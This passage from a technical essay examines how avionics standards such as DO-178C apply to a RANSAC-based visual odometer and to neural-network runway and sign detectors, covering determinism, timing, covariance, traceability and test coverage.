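| 0.7 | 11 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 153 |
| 0.3 | 169 | 746 |
| 0.2 | 574 | 2,540 |

Reducing the misses from one image in 100 to one in 720 million takes only about four times as many draws. A fall in the share of good landmarks increases the number of draws needed much more.

The last column is only illustrative and can't be used as a safety figure. It assumes that images are independent and that every miss is an undetected error, and neither assumption is realistic. Misses would cluster, because an aircraft crossing plain concrete has poor landmarks for several seconds, but the program could detect many of them, since few landmarks would agree with any position.

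The formula is also slightly optimistic, as Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, point out. Drawing one good landmark leaves a smaller share of good ones for the next pick. With n landmarks in total, the exact chance of a clean draw of three is

(wn / n) × ((wn − 1) / (n − 1)) × ((wn − 2) / (n − 2)).

For 300 landmarks, half of them good, the required number of draws rises only from 153 to 155. For 20 landmarks it rises to 184, and a program that stopped at 153 would fail 29 times as often as the budget allows. Schönberger and colleagues found the approximate formula in the vast majority of RANSAC programs. In one of their tests, which matched two views of a flat surface using 20 points, the exact formula improved the accuracy score by about 10 per cent. They also note that raising p is a poor remedy because it wastes draws on easy images.

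A larger difficulty is that the program does not know w. It estimates w from the best agreement found so far and adjusts the number of draws as it goes. If, in the example of the airliner crossing in front of the stopped aircraft, 70 per cent of the landmarks are on the airliner and 30 per cent on the taxiway, the program soon draws three points on the airliner, finds that 70 per cent of the landmarks agree, and stops after 11 draws. A 99 per cent chance of drawing three taxiway points would take 169 draws. The program would still reject the position they gave because fewer landmarks would agree with it, so more draws would only make the wrong answer more certain.

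### Repeatability, processors and time

Engineers use "determinism" for several requirements that need different evidence. One is repeatable output, and *Determinism in Autonomy for Applications in the National Airspace System (NAS)* defines "ideal determinism" as exactly repeatable outputs from exactly repeatable inputs and initial conditions. Boniol and colleagues say that DO-178C requires much the same thing, and conclude that vision programs with random steps have great difficulty meeting this requirement.

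As published, eVO does not meet it. Sanfourche and colleagues ran the program repeatedly on the same images from the 70-metre drone flight, which ended where it began. The final position was wrong by 61 centimetres on average along one horizontal axis, with a scatter of 34 centimetres between runs. When they let the program keep each map for longer, the average error fell to 33 centimetres but the scatter rose to 60. Averages over long recordings can hide this variation between runs. Fifty runs on the KITTI recordings gave an average drift of 1.46 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.015 percentage points.

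A related DO-178C objective requires developers, from level C upwards, to ensure the accuracy and behaviour of the proposed algorithms, "especially in the area of discontinuities". The source is *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that sets out the standard's objectives as an explicit argument. At level B, which Boniol and colleagues assume for the odometer, the developer must meet this objective with independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. RANSAC has many discontinuities, because if two positions have almost equal support, a single landmark can switch the answer from one to the other.

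Another demand is for identical results on different processors. The closest objective in Holloway and Graydon's account is that the object code must be compatible with the target computer, the one on the aircraft, and the evidence includes tests on that computer. This objective does not require results to match a desktop machine's to the last digit. A developer needs identical results across processors mainly to reuse desktop test results, or to let two redundant channels check each other by looking for exactly equal outputs.

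DO-178C is clearer about the requirement for a bounded running time. Rapita Systems places worst-case execution time under section 6.3.4f, which says developers should account for the effects of the compiler, linker and hardware. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, a web page from a maker of code-analysis tools, lists worst-case execution time, memory use and the absence of run-time errors under the objective that code be accurate and consistent.

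Boniol and colleagues think vision software can meet this demand, but the timings published for eVO do not yet show it. With the FAST detector, an ordinary image took 12 milliseconds on average and 31 at most. An image that required a new map took 56 on average and 73 at most. At 20 images a second, the computer has 50 milliseconds for each. The program keeps up on average if new maps are infrequent, but it typically finishes an image that needs one late. Each maximum is also only the longest time the team observed in ten runs, and another scene could take longer.

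### A fixed seed and a limit on draws

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. An obvious reply to Boniol and colleagues is to fix the seed and set a maximum number of draws. The program then gives the same output for the same images and starting state, as long as nothing else varies, such as the order in which parallel tasks finish.

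This reply settles their objection to unrepeatable runs. It also seems to satisfy the principle that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation, which *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) identifies as underlying current certification. A developer can write the seed, the random-number formula and the limit into the low-level requirements. Programmers should also restart the sequence for every image, because otherwise the draws for one image depend on how many the program made for all the earlier images.

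Limiting the number of draws replaces the timing problem with an accuracy problem. Suppose a developer allows 746 draws, enough for the example budget when 30 per cent of the landmarks are good. If only 20 per cent are good, the program fails to draw a clean sample in about 0.25 per cent of images, or 180 an hour. It has to recognise those images and report them as doubtful.

The answer is just as sensitive to the draw when the seed is fixed. A particular recording will now always succeed or always fail, but in flight a little extra noise in one pixel can add a landmark to the list, so that the same random numbers select different triplets. A tester who replays a recording a thousand times with one seed learns no more than from the first replay. Testers learn more by using many seeds, as the eVO team did, examining the worst results, and then fixing one seed for flight. Redundant channels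 that share a seed and a camera image will make the same unlucky draws. If they have different seeds, their positions will differ slightly even when both channels are sound, so the comparison between them needs a tolerance.

Designers may be able to achieve good accuracy without random draws. *Robust And Accurate Deterministic Visual Odometry* (2020), from the navigation company SBG Systems, reports lower average errors on KITTI than ORB-SLAM2, a widely used navigation program. Its method takes an average of 0.07 seconds per image on one processor core, or about 14 images a second, but this average again doesn't set an upper limit on how long an image could take.

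### A solver that settles on the wrong position

Even with no randomness, the least-squares solver depends on where it starts. The earlier example had a landmark 50 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right, which later appeared 100 pixels from the image centre. Suppose the solver knows that the camera moved straight ahead and only has to find the distance t. The landmark should appear at

u(t) = 4000 / (50 − t).

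Starting from t = 0, the solver predicts 80 pixels, which is 20 too few. Each metre of movement adds 1.6 pixels at that point, so the solver increases t by 20 / 1.6 = 12.5 metres. This overshoots the correct 10 metres because the relation between movement and pixels is curved. Repeating the calculation from 12.5 gives 10.16, then 10.0006.

Starting from t = 60, which would put the camera beyond the landmark, the same calculation gives 72.5, then 108, then 248, and continues to diverge. A real program would reject such a start. But with six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, and hundreds of landmarks, there can be several estimates where any small change makes the fit worse, and the solver may settle on any of them. RANSAC supplies eVO's starting point, so a bad random sample can affect the refined answer too. A developer can limit the number of steps and check that the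 last one was small, but that check shows only that the solver has settled on an estimate, not necessarily the best fit.

### When the stated error is too small

Boniol and colleagues include the calculation of the covariance in their outline of eVO, although the 2013 article does not describe it. A common formula is

C = σ² (JᵀJ)⁻¹,

where σ is the typical error in locating a landmark in the image. The matrix J records how many pixels each landmark would move for a small change in each part of the camera's position and orientation. If a tiny movement of the camera would shift many landmarks noticeably, the images fix the position tightly and C is small.

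Apply this to the passing airliner, with only sideways movement unknown. Suppose the program follows 100 landmarks on the airliner, 50 metres away. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a sideways movement of one metre shifts each landmark by 16 pixels. If each measurement is off by about half a pixel, the standard deviation of the camera's position is

0.5 / (16 × √100) ≈ 0.003 metres.

The airliner moves at 5 metres per second, or 25 centimetres between images, so after one image the odometer is wrong by 25 centimetres while its stated uncertainty is 3 millimetres. If the system calculated a protection level from that uncertainty, as satellite receivers do, the bound would be less than 2 centimetres. The uncertainty formula measures how consistent the landmarks are with a single estimated movement, and it assumes that the landmarks themselves were stationary.

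An estimator is consistent, in the sense used here, if its stated uncertainty correctly describes its actual errors. Boniol and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an odometer loses consistency. The first is a confusing scene, such as the airliner, which usually has a brief effect. The second comes from the curved relation between images and position, and it can let the error grow continuously while the covariance stays small. The program has to calculate J at the estimated position because the true one is unknown. If the estimated heading is wrong, J is wrong as well, and the calculation can include information about the heading that the images do not contain. A heading error of one degree produces a sideways position error of 1.7 metres after 100 metres of travel.

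Testers who know the true position can check for an overconfident covariance. If e is the error in the six numbers that describe position and orientation, and C is the reported covariance, then eᵀC⁻¹e should average about 6. In the airliner example, which has one unknown, it should average 1, but it comes to 6,400. The check needs accurate reference measurements, and Boniol and colleagues say that in practice nobody can collect these for all operating conditions. DLR's proposed test for finding the best possible fit would help when the solver settles on a poor fit, but it would not correct an overconfident covariance.

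### Frozen networks and the hardware beneath them

A frozen network usually fits DO-178C better than the hand-designed odometer on repeatability and timing, even though no engineer chose its weights. It applies the same multiplications and additions to every image, with no random draws and no search that takes longer in difficult scenes. On a single processor core, it normally gives the same output every time and takes nearly the same time to do so, although code that processes the results afterwards may take longer when the network has found many objects. Boniol and colleagues say that certifying the software that implements a deep network should not require a change in current practice, and they see the difficulty in the learned algorithm.

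Identical results on different processors are hard to achieve for both. Computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Developers often run networks on graphics processors because these do many calculations at once. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and two processor models may combine the parts in different orders. Even the same model may change the order from run to run unless the programmer fixes it.

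Compilers and mathematical libraries can also change the result. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* shows how these effects cause rare errors that are very hard to diagnose in an innocent-looking piece of code based on real industrial software. It also argues that such arithmetic can be analysed reliably, and cites successful analyses of fly-by-wire software. For a network, a difference in the last digit matters mainly when a confidence score is almost exactly at the threshold. In the odometer, it can change whether a landmark counts as agreeing, and so which of two quite different positions wins the vote.

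*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, accepts that the flight computer will usually differ from the one used to train the network. It asks developers to make sure that the performance guarantees still hold after the transfer, and to check running time and memory use on the new hardware. It allows small numerical differences if the network still meets the required accuracy.

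Multi-core processors make timing less predictable for either component. The cores share memory and internal connections, so one program may have to wait while another uses them. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) applies to software at levels A to C. At level B, the applicant must identify every way programs could interfere with each other and verify the means of limiting the effects. Unless the design prevents or limits the interference, the applicant must test the software on the actual processor with everything else running.

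The FAA circular takes its definition of determinism from DO-297, guidance on computers that host several aircraft functions. The definition requires "the ability to produce a predictable outcome" repeatably and within a specific period. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) uses the same wording. According to Rapita Systems, the authorities chose it because no multicore system can meet DO-178C's definition. If so, they have already adapted the concept to allow useful hardware. That is a better precedent for seeded random sampling than for unseeded sampling.

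eVO would need changes to fit this guidance. The 2013 version divided its work between two cores under Ubuntu, a general-purpose operating system, and saved about 8 milliseconds by doing so. Such systems normally move tasks between cores as they run, which the FAA's circular does not cover unless the applicant can show that firm limits keep the behaviour deterministic. A developer could assign each task permanently to one core.

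The circular's treatment of graphics processors is less clear. It exempts interactions between cores that communicate only over conventional aircraft data connections and do not share memory, and this exemption includes graphics processors controlled by another core. On many small embedded chips, however, the graphics processor shares memory with the main cores, so an applicant would have to settle with the FAA whether the exemption still applies.

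## A network that finds the runway: tracing code to function

A frozen network avoids most of the odometer's problems with determinism, but it has a problem with traceability because the weights that determine most of its output can't be individually traced to requirements.

The Swiss company Daedalean has built a landing system that shows the problem in detail. Daedalean and EASA first studied it between July 2019 and March 2020, and EASA published their report as *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. A year-long project with the FAA followed. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, its development and its flight tests.

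### From image to guidance

The system guides small private aircraft towards hard-surface runways in daylight and clear weather. It works from 2 nautical miles before the runway to 0.3, or from about 3.7 kilometres to 560 metres. A forward-facing camera takes six images a second, each of 12.3 megapixels, and the software processes them in five steps:

1. A first network, the detector, draws a box around each runway in the full image, and conventional tracking software follows the boxes from one image to the next.
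2. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software cuts out the area around it and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels.
3. A second network, the extractor, turns this small image into six numbers. Two locate the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if they continued into the distance. Three are angles that describe how the edges lean and spread. The last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway.
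4. A fixed formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway.
5. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a series of noisy estimates, smooths the result, and the software calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path.

The formula in step 4 also needs the runway's true width, because a single camera cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one further off. This width comes from a database, and if it is 5 per cent too small, the calculated distance and height will both be 5 per cent too small. The angle of descent depends on their ratio, so it stays nearly correct.

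The extractor consists of four networks with the same structure, each with about 2.25 million adjustable numbers. The software averages their answers and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Each network also estimates the uncertainty of its own answer.

Daedalean trained its network to produce the six numbers instead of going straight from the image to the aircraft's position. People can check these numbers because the software can use them to draw the runway's outline over the camera image. If the outline fits the runway and the database width is right, the position must be right. Only the step from image to outline depends on learning, and engineers can write requirements for the formula and the filter in the usual way.

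### Two flights in Florida

Daedalean demonstrated a prototype on 31 March 2021 in a Cessna 182, with the camera under the right wing and FAA staff on board. The two flights included eighteen approaches at three airports. The training data contained 25 earlier approaches to runway 10 at Sebastian, two to runway 23 there, four to the runway at Melbourne, and none to either runway at Vero Beach. The prototype's computer was so slow that the detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds. The team had also switched off the unfinished check for unfamiliar images.

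The first flight took place around midday in clear weather. On the first approach to Sebastian, the system engaged 1.9 nautical miles out, and its guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. On two other approaches, the pilot made sharp turns on purpose, and the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The system gave good guidance on two of the four approaches to runway 12L at Vero Beach. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system never settled on the right one and gave no guidance because its uncertainty was high. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like the two ends of a runway.

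The second flight began shortly before sunset. All three approaches to Vero Beach's runway 12R went well despite severe glare, apart from a small error in distance and height that the team attributed to an incorrect runway width in the database. The system therefore gave good guidance on five of its seven approaches to runways absent from the training data. At Sebastian it engaged later as the light faded, though always more than a nautical mile out. It did not engage for the final landing, when the light was well below its stated limits. FAA pilots said that in the evening it failed to detect a runway they could see. The camera's exposure limit of 5 milliseconds made its images darker than the pilots' view.

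Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. That is reasonable for a prototype, but the flights could not measure its accuracy closely because the only reference was GPS, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres. The system measures glide path angles from a point one kilometre beyond the near end of the runway. From that point, 10 metres spans about 0.13 degrees when the aircraft is 1.9 nautical miles out and 0.37 degrees when it is 0.3 nautical miles out. Near the end of the approach, the uncertainty in the reference was therefore larger than the 0.3 degrees of agreement it was used to check.

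The errors on stored images are more informative, because people had marked the runway in each one. The table gives the extractor's error, partway through its development, in locating the near end of the runway. The last column gives the share of errors smaller than the standard deviation the extractor reported. That share should be about 68 per cent.

| Images, none used in training | Median error | 95% of errors below | Within reported standard deviation |
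|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 pixels | 18.3 pixels | 76% |
| Other approaches to Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 pixels | 31.9 pixels | 80% |
| Other approaches to Valkaria, Florida | 1.8 pixels | 12.9 pixels | 63% |
| Other approaches to Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 pixels | 51.6 pixels | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels | 27% |

The median error on unfamiliar runways was about eleven times that on random images from the training flights. The extractor's error estimates were also too low on unfamiliar runways, which is more dangerous because the rest of the system relies on those estimates. Balduzzi and colleagues infer that the network had memorised some features of the training runways, and call for data from more runways.

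### Following the chain

The assurance level determines how much of DO-178C applies. For a system that only advises a pilot in clear daylight, Balduzzi and colleagues classify wrong guidance without a warning as a major failure. They assign level C to guidance and level D to runway detection. If the aircraft landed itself, the same error could be catastrophic, and guidance would need level A.

Most of the difficulties below would not apply to the detector at level D, but an authority might not accept that level. The team itself lists locking onto something that is not a runway among the causes of wrong guidance, and a component that contributes to a major failure condition normally needs level C.

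Balduzzi and colleagues sort the extractor's requirements into two groups. Some apply to the software that runs the network, which must, for example, handle up to 50 layers and finish one calculation in under 5 milliseconds. Others apply to the network itself, which must, for example, output the geometry of a runway in the image. The two groups differ in how well they can be traced along the DO-178C chain.

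| Link | Software that runs the network | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | Calculate the output of a given network within 5 milliseconds | Output the geometry of the runway |
| Low-level requirement | Multiply, add, and replace negative sums with zero, in a stated order | None that an engineer can write from the requirement above |
| Source code | A programmer writes it and a reviewer compares it with the low-level requirement | A training program produces the numbers |
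| Tests | Small networks with answers worked out by hand | Images with the runway marked by people |

The software is easy to test. With weights of 2 and −1, a constant of 0.5, and inputs of 3 and 4, a unit must output 2 × 3 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5. A few hundred such cases, including very large and very small numbers, would thoroughly test the arithmetic, but not whether the network can find a runway.

The weights break the traceability chain at its second link. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks because neither the weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that trace to specific requirements. This is slightly overstated for the code, since a line that multiplies and adds does trace to a requirement to multiply and add, though that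 requirement has nothing to do with runways.

Daedalean does keep another kind of trace. Its storage system gives every set of files a digital fingerprint and records the fingerprints of the files that went into it. An engineer can therefore trace a finished network back to its training images, the markings people made, and the original flight recordings. If someone later discovers a batch of bad markings, engineers can use the records to find which networks learned from it, but not which weights it affected or what any weight is for.

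### Weights as requirements or as parameter data

One way to repair the chain would be to treat the weights as low-level requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, quote DO-178C's definition of these as requirements "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". A list of weights seems to qualify, since a programmer could implement a statement such as "weight 1,204,377 shall be 0.0183" exactly.

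DO-178C would then require the developer to show that each low-level requirement complies with the high-level requirements and traces to them. The extractor's four networks would have about nine million low-level requirements, and reviewing them at one minute each would take 150,000 hours. Even with that time, a reviewer could not tell whether a weight of 0.0183 helps find a runway better than 0.0184 does, because the effect of one weight depends on the others.

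The developer could call the weights derived requirements, but would then have to justify each one to the safety team. For HLR-2 in the landing-gear example, the team could discuss what happens when the altimeter fails, but it could not have a similar discussion about an individual weight.

A second way is to treat the weights as a parameter data item. In DO-178C, this means data, such as a configuration table, that influences how software behaves without changing the executable code, and that the developer manages separately. The high-level requirements must define the structure of the data, the permitted attributes of each element and, where applicable, its value. Balduzzi and colleagues come close to this approach by listing the weights as a separate configuration item, but they do not argue that the rules for parameter data would be enough.

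Some of those rules suit weights well. A developer can specify the number, format and range of the values in the file, and can check that the aircraft has loaded the right version. Testers can also show that the software correctly handles any file that meets the specification.

The developer must also verify that each element has the correct value. For the runway database, that means comparing the recorded width with a survey. A weight has no such reference value, so the only meaningful test is to run the software and the weights together on images and compare the results with the high-level requirement. DO-178C allows a developer to verify code and data together, but the developer then loses the main benefit of parameter data, the freedom to change the file without retesting the whole program.

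Treating the weights as parameter data is still the better choice, because nobody has to pretend that individual weights have a rationale. But verification then depends almost entirely on tests against the high-level requirement. In conventional software, structural coverage and reviews of the detailed design support those tests.

### Two networks with the same coverage

A single unit with two inputs is enough to show why structural coverage cannot reveal gaps in the testing of a network. The unit calculates max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), which takes two lines of code:

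`s = w1*x1 + w2*x2 + b;`
`if (s < 0) s = 0;`

Let x₁ be the brightness of a strip of ground and x₂ the brightness of the ground beside it, both from 0 to 1. A positive output means "runway". Network A has weights 1 and 1 with b = −1, so it responds when the whole scene is bright. Network B has weights 1 and −1 with b = −0.5, so it responds when the strip is much brighter than its surroundings.

| Scene | Strip | Surroundings | Network A | Network B |
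|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: pale runway in grass | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 (runway) | 0.2 (runway) |
| Test 2: dark field | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 (none) | 0 (none) |
| Untested: snow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 (runway) | 0 (none) |

Both networks pass both tests. The two tests run every line and produce both outcomes of the only decision, which gives full statement coverage, decision coverage and modified condition/decision coverage. Network A still reports a runway in a field of snow. For almost any other weights, a tester could find two inputs, one on each side of zero, that covered all the code.

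Coverage could expose the stray instruction in the landing-gear example because that instruction was a separate piece of code. It can't isolate Network A's response to snow in this way, because the same multiplication and addition also produce the correct response to a runway in grass.

In a full network, one image is usually enough for full code coverage, because the same few lines run for every unit and some of the sums will be positive and others negative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

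Researchers have proposed measures that count units, or neurons, instead of lines of code. Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced the simplest, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. *DeepGauge* (2018), by Lei Ma and colleagues, divides the range of values that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Unlike line coverage, these measures depend on the weights. But in the example above, test 1 alone gives both networks full neuron coverage and leaves the snow untested. Requiring tests for every combination of active and inactive neurons would be stricter, but even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ combinations.

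The evidence that higher neuron coverage finds more faults is weak. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by generating images designed to increase coverage. Test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, and their images looked less natural. *DeepXplore* did find thousands of wrong answers, but its method also searched for inputs on which several networks disagreed and used that disagreement to identify suspect answers, so the result is little evidence about coverage by itself.

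### A dataset in place of a requirement

An engineer who tried to refine the requirement "output the geometry of the runway" into rules about pixels might start by describing a runway as a pale strip with straight edges. But wet asphalt can be darker than the grass beside it, so the engineer would need a rule for rain. A canal also has straight edges that converge with distance. White markings would help distinguish the runway from a canal, but glare can hide them, and a rule for glare would have to specify which bright pixels are glare and which are paint. Every rule requires the software to recognize something else, which needs its own rules.

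Aravantinos and Diehl argue that we should expect this wherever a network is worth using. If engineers could break the function down into low-level requirements, they could program it by hand. They use networks for tasks that people have tried and failed to break down this way. Computer vision is the clearest example, since researchers spent decades designing methods by hand. The problem therefore comes from the function, so a different kind of learned component would have it too.

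Balduzzi and colleagues' sample requirements fit this account. The extractor must identify runways in images with a brightness between 30 and 140 and a contrast between 25 and 95, at distances between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles. These requirements are precise and testable, but they specify only when the network has to work, which doesn't help a programmer write code that recognises a runway.

Daedalean's team collected over 200,000 real images at 14 airports, and trained annotators marked the runway in each, taking about 20 seconds per image. The team added 30,000 computer-generated images and produced about 100 million training samples by cropping, rotating and otherwise altering the originals. Each marked image works like a requirement for one case because it gives an input and the correct output. According to Cima and colleagues, data and code now drive the function together, whereas code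 alone did before.

Aravantinos and Diehl propose replacing the low-level requirements and the software architecture with the training data, the structure of the network, and the settings of the training program. Together these contain all the information the training program needs to produce the weights, which is close to what DO-178C asks low-level requirements to give a programmer. Their proposal has no low-level tests, and it replaces the high-level tests with a set of labelled test images. No network can be expected to pass on every image, so someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable, whereas a failed test of conventional software normally means that there is something to correct.

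Linking images directly to a broad requirement does not explain why each one is in the dataset. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns, for example, every image will show a town. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore suggest an intermediate document that divides the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, so that each image has a specific reason to be included.

Balduzzi and colleagues do something similar with flight conditions. They divided the range of possible aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes, about 700 of which contained at least one image. Most of the empty boxes represented positions too dangerous to fly. They also found that they needed more images of bad weather, deserts and runways wider than 50 metres. This serves part of the purpose of traceability, since it can show that developers have forgotten something. The check is coarse because one image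 is enough to fill a box, and it can't cover conditions that nobody has thought of.

Traceability is also meant to find behaviour that nobody asked for, and a dataset is a poor substitute for a requirement for this purpose. The extractor's four networks have the same structure and learned from the same data, but each started from different random weights. The design relies on them making different mistakes. Four correct programs written from a complete specification would give the same answer to every input, but these networks can agree on the training images and still differ on a new one, because the training data does not specify the correct answer for other images.

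The team looked for unwanted behaviour by blurring small squares of the image and measuring how much the calculated position changed. The extractor was most sensitive to the runway's corners and edges and to the horizon, which is reassuring. But on an approach to Buochs, it relied less on the runway's corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer. This may be harmless, or the extractor may fail when the airport puts up a new building. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that such methods cannot show with certainty how the network will behave on new images.

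The examples can also be wrong. In one of the extractor's largest apparent errors, the network had found the runway and the person had marked it incorrectly. Conventional requirements contain mistakes too, but reviewers read all of them. Daedalean's developers inspected a small random sample of each batch of markings to decide whether to accept or reject the whole batch.

The project also had no separate set of test images. Because the system was still in its design phase, Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on the images that had guided their design choices, which tends to make results too favourable. They estimate that collecting a million test images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that annotating them would take 20 people about six weeks.

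### Industry's findings and a dispute about predictability

Two industry groups examined the wider problem while Daedalean was developing its system. *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) describes the work of specialists from ten organisations, including Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research body at Texas A&M University, ran the project. The group found a large literature on machine learning but little research on assuring its safety. It concluded that developers must manage training data properly and check the system at each stage of development. It expected the first networks used in commercial aviation to stop learning before they entered service. The group thought a separate monitor could keep such a system safe if it could detect and block bad outputs quickly enough.

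Like Cima and colleagues, AVSI says that training data defines the behaviour of these systems. One question AVSI set for the project was how much retraining a network needs after a change to a sensor or to the network's structure. In conventional software, engineers use traces to find the parts that a change affects and retest them. But retraining a network can alter every weight at once, which leaves a developer little basis for repeating only some of the tests.

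SAE International published the second study, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988), in April 2021. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that produced it also outlined what a new standard would have to contain. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both studies concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own to give adequate confidence in machine learning, though most of it could still be kept. Balduzzi and colleagues compared DO-178C with their own W-shaped process, which adds steps for data and training, and found that configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authorities applied without change.

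The groups' members described the problem differently. When the European half of the committee was created in 2019, it spoke of AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins Aerospace, say that a network's outputs are statistically consistent with its training data and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. They reject the idea that the outputs are random or unpredictable.

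They are right about randomness if the network is frozen. Their claim about similar inputs is weaker, because images that look similar to people may not be similar to a network. A pilot would consider an unfamiliar runway much like a familiar one, yet the extractor's errors were many times larger on the unfamiliar one. A consistent network can also still be wrong, and if it misjudges a particular runway, it will probably do so on every approach. Consistency is useful because it lets testers estimate how often a frozen network is wrong, as long as their images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

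## A runway-sign classifier built to meet the existing standards

The traceability chain for a network breaks at the low-level requirements, but DO-178C requires those only from level C upwards. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021) therefore argued that developers can certify some learned components under today's standards. It was written by Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich and Johann Schumann, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (2022), they tried out the argument on a hypothetical system that reads runway and taxiway signs.

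### The system and its images

The team imagined three products that use the same network. The first reads signs aloud to the pilots, who can still see the signs, so a failure is minor and level D is enough. The second watches for signs such as "do not enter", warns the crew, and brakes if they do not react, so it needs level C. The third would feed the signs directly into the steering decisions of an aircraft that taxis itself, and would need level B or A.

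The software shrinks each camera image to 128 by 128 pixels. YOLOv2, a compact and widely used detection network, draws a box around each sign and classifies the sign as a red mandatory sign or a yellow information sign. Ordinary character-recognition software then reads the text inside the box. The system requirements specify 95 per cent precision for finding signs and for identifying their content, but the published results cover only finding and classifying them.

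The team found no public collection of airport sign images, so it made one with the flight simulator FlightGear. A script placed the camera at random points along taxi routes at four US airports, in varied weather and light. The simulator's database contains the position of every sign, so the script could label the images automatically, at about 30 a minute on an ordinary laptop processor. From about 1,000 images the team kept 500, using 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for tuning and 30 per cent for testing. It also hand-labelled about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube.

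Dmitriev and colleagues report an average precision above 99 per cent on about 200 test images, simulated and real combined. If each image showed one sign and the network made no mistakes, a tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate was below about 1.5 per cent.

Even that conclusion would require test images that had played no part in developing the network. When the network did badly on the simulated test images, the team studied the failures, corrected faulty labels, added training images and tested again until it passed. The team also used the real frames for further training after testing on them. The 99 per cent figure therefore comes at least partly from images that influenced the network's development.

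The team also used "precision" in an unusual sense, to mean the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present. Most researchers call this recall. A false detection, such as a box drawn around a lorry, does not lower this figure. The team tested for false detections separately, using images of lettered objects that were not signs.

### Level D, objective by objective

The argument is based on DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development. Engineers often design a control law as an executable model, which the software team then turns into code. DO-331 lets such a model serve as the low-level requirements, while the written requirements behind it serve as the high-level ones. Dmitriev and colleagues treat a trained network the same way. Training happens at system level, before the software process begins, and the software team receives a finished model. At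 level D, the team doesn't have to trace or review low-level requirements, so it doesn't have to explain the network's weights.

The case study works through eleven development and verification objectives.

| Level D objective | How the team addressed it |
|---|---|
| Develop high-level requirements | Wrote requirements for the network and counted the training images as part of them |
| Pass derived requirements to the safety process | Called every requirement derived, because no aircraft project existed; carried out no formal safety assessment |
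| Develop a software architecture | Judged this unnecessary within a single network |
| Produce object code and load it on the target computer | Left to conventional methods |
| Show that high-level requirements comply with system requirements | Used one set of written requirements as both; reviewed the training images against it |
| Trace high-level requirements to system requirements | Same approach |
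| Show that high-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Peer review of the text and the images |
| Show that the object code complies with them | Ran the network on test images on a PC |
| Show that the object code is robust | Tested dim scenes, poor visibility and lettering that was not a sign |
| Show that it is compatible with the target computer | Left to conventional methods |
| Show that the tests cover the high-level requirements | Sorted test images into folders named after requirements; reviewed the folders |

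Most of the other level D objectives concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority, which hardly depend on the kind of software. One concerns the separation of software at different levels, which does not apply when all the software is at level D.

The remaining objective requires parameter data to be correct and complete, and it applies even at level D. If the weights were classified as parameter data, a developer would have to verify all the behaviour they produce. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they do not classify the weights that way. The parameter-data classification suits weights better at higher levels, but at level D it adds an obligation that classifying them as low-level requirements avoids. An authority could object that the choice of label adds no knowledge about the weights.

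Using one set of requirements for two stages also has a cost. The system requirements call for recognition of any sign less than 75 metres away and within 20 degrees to either side. The network's own requirements cover only signs that are 10 to 30 pixels high. If 128 pixels span 40 degrees, the focal length is

64 / tan 20° ≈ 176 pixels,

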